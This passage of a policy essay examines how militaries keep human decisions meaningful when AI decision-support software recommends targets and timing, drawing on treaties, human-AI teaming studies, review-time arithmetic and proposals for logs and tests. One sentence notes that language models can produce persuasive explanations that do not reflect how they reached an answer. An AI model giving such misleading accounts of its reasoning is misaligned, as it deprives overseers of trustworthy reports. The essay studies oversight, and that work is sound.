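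The United States was more explicit in its Political Declaration of 2023, which more than 50 states have joined. The declaration counts decision support systems as military AI and calls for training that reduces automation bias. The February draft also included human control over actions that inform nuclear decisions, but the final November version left this out.

Countries revived that promise at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries endorsed it in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI, were not among them.

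| Text or process | Does it cover advice? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC recommendations | Yes | None |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Political commitment by members |
| British defence rules, 2024 | Yes | Binding inside the defence ministry |
| Chinese position papers, 2021 and 2022 | Only in general terms | National policy statements |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, by name | Not legally binding |
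| REAIM declarations | Yes | Not legally binding |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Yes | Recommendation to states |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No | No treaty so far |

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 that covers more than weapons. But the negotiations that could produce binding rules, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal only with lethal autonomous weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres has called these weapons "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. Such a treaty would probably not cover planning software, because the negotiators are discussing only systems that select and engage targets. A state could sign it and still let a program recommend every target and the hour of the attack, as long as a person gave the order.

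## What makes a human decision more than a formality?

Law and policy assign the decision to a person, but they can't ensure that the person is able to make it. Someone who gives the order may still decide very little. If an officer approves whatever appears on the screen, the outcome is the same as if the software had acted alone, except that the officer can be blamed. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

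A real decision requires time to examine and question the advice, and at least one source of information other than the software under review. The person also needs enough competence to notice a mistake and the freedom to refuse without being punished. These conditions depend on each other. For example, an expert with an hour to spare can't check a target if the software is the only source of information about it.

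Freedom to refuse is probably the hardest of these to observe. A commander who praises the team with the most approved targets discourages refusals without forbidding them. The software's default also matters. A busy officer who stays silent consents to a request if the software forwards it unless someone objects within a minute, but refuses it if the software waits for approval.

When reviewers rarely reject the software's recommendations, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. A headquarters could find out which by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise. If the reviewers catch only 2 of 20, their approvals in wartime deserve little confidence.

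### Seventy-two seconds

If software makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 people share the review, each person must review 50, with 72 seconds for each. This is an illustration that combines two separate claims from Probasco, that a targeting cell had roughly 20 people and that army leaders hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour. Nobody has shown 20 people reviewing at that rate. The real time could well be shorter, since some of the 20 would have other work. If only five of them reviewed recommendations, they would have 18 seconds for each one.

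An average can also make the problem look worse than it is. If reviewers can dismiss 900 of the 1,000 recommendations in ten seconds each, they use two and a half of their 20 working hours, which leaves more than ten minutes for each of the other 100. But if the software chooses which 100 get the longer review, its most confident mistakes will get the shortest, so reviewers should also closely examine a random sample of the other 900.

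Armed forces may be tempted to use the software to cut staff. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. This distinction is useful because with fewer reviewers, there is less time to check each recommendation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that officers may do less cross-checking because they assume the software has already done it.

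### Do people and AI decide better together?

Even with enough time, a person and a program together may do worse than one of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

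The losses came mainly from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance. Relative skill mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

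| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to distrust the software. If so, an officer's approval adds most where the officer would have done well without the software.

Comparing the combination of a person and a program with the better of the two alone is a strict test. If the two are equally good, luck will make one of them score higher in any given experiment, and the combination has to beat that higher score. A headquarters also rarely knows in advance which of them is better at judging an enemy's intentions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

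But the loss reappeared in later research. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them new. By 26 October 2026 the collection included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone in the 171 comparisons that included it (−0.35).

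Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review included too few such experiments to be sure of this. The newer result is only a correlation, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. But dividing the work this way suits decisions about timing. Software could calculate when each convoy will arrive, while officers judge whether the enemy commander is likely to attack before then. Asking an officer to approve every travel time would probably add little.

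These averages can't settle how a headquarters should work. They do not distinguish a small mistake from a disastrous one, and the experiments did not study enemies who try to deceive the software. Where the law requires a person to judge an attack, it is more relevant to compare people using AI with people working alone, and in that comparison AI helped on average.

### Judging before seeing the advice

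One easy way to keep a person's judgement independent is to have them write down an estimate before they see the machine's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard research design of this kind, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. The difference between their two answers shows how much the advice influenced them. A headquarters that kept such records could learn whether its officers tend to change their minds when they should.

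*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers that tested whether judging before seeing the AI's advice also improves decisions. Judging first helped mainly when the AI was wrong. Participants who saw wrong advice before judging did worse than a group without AI. When the advice was right, participants did better than that group in either order.

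Judging first does not fully protect people from wrong AI advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Wrong feedback still lowered overall accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and students' accuracy by 9.6. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

People who have already formed an opinion may also ignore good advice. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of product reviews, found that AI summaries influenced people most when they read them before other customers' reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion. An officer who has written "no attack" might likewise ignore a correct warning.

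None of these studies involved soldiers, and writing down a considered estimate would take most of 72 seconds. The measure seems best suited to the few decisions that matter most, such as whether to mobilise or when to begin an offensive.

### Sources, error rates and expertise

A reviewer can check advice more quickly if the screen shows where it came from. For a building, the most useful detail may be when someone last looked at it. For a warning of attack, it may be how many separate observations the warning is based on and which sensors are switched off.

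Confidence scores are of limited help to operators. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and that armed forces generally have no tools to alert operators when an error is more likely. The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference, but in the 2026 update, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone.

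Telling users how often a system fails may work better than a general caution. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told one group the AI's percentage of errors, another its percentage of correct recommendations, and a control group neither. They conclude that warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI. But in the research Requarth reported, warnings did not help, so a headquarters should not rely on them alone.

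Human review cannot rely on experience alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

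CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass exams and that units renew their certification regularly. The mammogram results suggest that these exams should include cases where a system gives wrong advice after being right many times in a row.

### The enemy's advocate and the second source

A command can also give a separate team the job of arguing the enemy's case. At our river, the team would look for ways to make the brigade watch the bridge while the attack came through the shallow water. It would need its own access to the reports, since a team that saw only the planners' summary would miss whatever the planners left out.

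There is little evidence that such teams work. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate section after the 1973 war, but the October 2023 attack still came as a surprise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also had doubts about formal competition between analysts, fearing that an estimate would become a debating contest in which rival institutions showed off their skill at advocacy.

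A language model could play the critic more cheaply than a second team, but it should not be the model that drafted the plan. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) identified 17 roles that people give language models in decisions. They found, using clinical cases, that the choice of role can change a model's output. Asking for objections may therefore produce information that asking for a recommendation would not.

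The case for a second independent source is easier to calculate. In the earlier example, an alert appeared before 90% of attacks and in 5% of ordinary weeks, and 2% of weeks had an attack. Here is what would happen over 1,000 weeks if the brigade added a second, independent sensor with the same error rates:

| Rule for acting | Attacks caught, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first sensor alone | 18 | 49 |
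| Both sensors must agree | About 16 | 2 or 3 |

Requiring a second source to agree with the first sensor removes about 95% of the false alarms but misses roughly two more attacks than relying on that sensor alone. That would be a poor trade for waking the bridge guard, since a false alarm there does little harm, but a much better one for irreversible steps such as blowing up the bridge or launching a preemptive attack. The benefit disappears if the second source is only another program analyzing the same picture.

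### Logs and realistic tests

A log can show whether an officer really made a decision, though it can't stop a bad one. It should record the officer's own estimate, the machine's advice, the sources on the screen, the time spent and the final choice. If an officer approved a strike in five seconds with ten pages of intelligence attached, investigators will know that the officer didn't read them in that time. Records of refusals are just as important, because they let a commander check whether people who refuse suffer for it later.

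Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to produce reasoning that is faithful as well as readable. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators should treat its explanations as leads and compare them with the original data.

Tests also need to resemble the conditions of war. In the DASH 3 experiment, 97% of the options from one AI planning tool were viable, but *The Machine Staff* notes that this result came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated written material beforehand, and that the experiment was a two-week sprint. In a real headquarters, reports arrive late, contradict each other and use different formats. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the similar example of an image classifier trained on sharp pictures that receives blurred ones in combat.

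Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose simulated "military ranges" to test systems under time pressure and in situations that could escalate. Such a test could include an opponent who uses decoys and a staff that has not slept. Testers should also switch the software off partway through, because officers who have relied on it for months may be out of practice at doing the work themselves. They would then have no alternative to offer, so they couldn't meaningfully refuse its advice.

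### Three explanations of a build-up

All these measures could still leave leaders with a single confident answer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this was the main fault of US estimates in 1984. Its 1990 study of the Soviet war scare recommended that analysts keep several full explanations open and give, for each one, the probability that it is correct and the risk of wrongly rejecting it.

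The board listed three possible explanations for the Soviet behaviour: Moscow was using propaganda to slow the American military build-up, factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, or Soviet leaders really feared a first strike. The board conceded that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought either of the first two most likely, but wrongly dismissing a genuine fear would have been far more dangerous.

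The same method can be applied to an enemy build-up across our river. In this invented example, the costs of wrongly rejecting each explanation are in arbitrary units:

| Explanation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy is holding an exercise | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| The enemy fears an attack by us | 30% | 40 | 12 |
| The enemy is preparing to attack | 10% | 200 | 20 |

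The board did not prescribe multiplication, but it is a simple way to combine the two weights. An attack is the least likely explanation, yet it has the largest product, so it deserves the most attention. This doesn't mean that the defender should behave as if an attack were certain. To choose a response, the staff has to estimate what each measure would cost under each explanation:

| Measure | Exercise (60%) | Fear (30%) | Attack (10%) | Average cost |
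|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 0 | 5 | 200 | 21.5 |
| Take quiet precautions | 2 | 5 | 80 | 10.7 |
| Mobilise publicly | 20 | 40 | 50 | 29 |

Quiet precautions, such as refuelling the reserve and moving aircraft to other bases, lead to the smallest average loss. If the chance that the enemy is afraid stays at 30%, these precautions remain the best choice as long as the chance of an attack is between about 1% and 48%. Analysts could therefore disagree widely about how likely an attack is and still recommend the same preparations.

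An unlikely explanation can also be a reason for restraint, as when American officers did not respond to the Soviet alert during Able Archer. A program that only ranks explanations by probability would give leaders no reason to consider holding back because of an unlikely one.

The method depends on honest estimates of loss. A minister who wants to mobilise can make almost any precaution look justified by raising the loss assigned to an unanswered attack from 200 to 2,000. Writing the numbers down at least lets colleagues challenge them. The board expected analysts to change their habits only if political leaders insisted on this kind of estimate.

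### Should authority shift as speed increases?

Some decisions come too quickly for careful human review. In the National Defense University article *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that the human role should change with the pace of events instead of staying at fixed control points. She distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts first, and a person supervises and can intervene. With a human near the loop, people shape the machine's aims, thresholds and framing.

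Annett's argument is persuasive where a fixed rule requiring human approval would be only a formality. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, an officer who has to approve each shot may either press the button without thinking or act too late to save the ship. Careful limits set the day before could reflect more human judgement than that approval. Annett still wants people to approve decisions that risk escalation.

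But speed and the risk of escalation often rise together. In a nuclear crisis, the pace would be a reason to give the machine more initiative, but the danger would be a reason to give it less. Annett wants the division of authority to depend on both, but does not say which should prevail. She also presents no experiment showing that staffs can move authority back and forth under pressure without getting confused about who holds it.

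Fixed decision points are meant for this situation. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree on which judgements stay human before they fully integrate the systems. It accepts that the present form of oversight can't keep working at machine speed and calls on governments to redesign it. Deciding in advance helps because frightened people are poorly placed to judge how much authority to give away. It also protects against an enemy who creates false urgency. If an alarm automatically shifts authority to the machine, a false alarm removes human control when it is needed most.

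Moving authority to AI agents slowly, one task at a time, can partly reconcile the two positions. At US Army Cyber Command, a governance board decides whether an agent may perform a task without human intervention (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In October 2026 Cyber Command's commander said that all such work still had a human in the loop. A board can adjust authority based on evidence of performance, rather than leaving the choice to whoever is on duty during an attack. But the tasks are routine, and doing them well would be weak evidence for letting an agent decide when to start an offensive.

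### Which decisions on timing are urgent?

The case for shifting authority depends on how many decisions really need machine speed. For decisions about timing, these rough figures suggest that few do:

| Decision | Time available | What mainly sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Seconds to minutes | The missile's flight |
| Hit a launcher before it moves | Minutes to hours | The launcher's crew |
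| Counterattack at the river | Hours | How fast both sides gather forces |
| Plan a day's air strikes | About three days | The headquarters' own schedule |
| Start a war | Days to months | Usually the leaders themselves |

A useful test is to ask how much advantage the commander would lose by waiting one more hour. In the river example, delaying the counterattack from 06:00 to 08:00 lowered the brigade's advantage only from 1.8 to 1.7. If the commander seriously doubts whether the enemy's main force has crossed, two hours of checking may be well worth that loss. The commander can't see this if a planning tool shows only the best start time, so the tool should also show how quickly the advantage declines afterwards.

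Some deadlines come from an organisation's own procedures. US forces plan their daily air missions on a 72-hour cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten. If software cut the cycle to 24 hours, a commander could strike two days sooner or spend part of the saved time checking targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also note that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless a headquarters also changes its decision roles and oversight.

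A preemptive attack is the hardest case because the decision may seem urgent even when it isn't. Leaders who think their missiles will be destroyed tonight have little time to look for a second source. Those with missiles on hidden submarines can wait for confirmation, so the time available depends partly on how a country chose to base its missiles years earlier.
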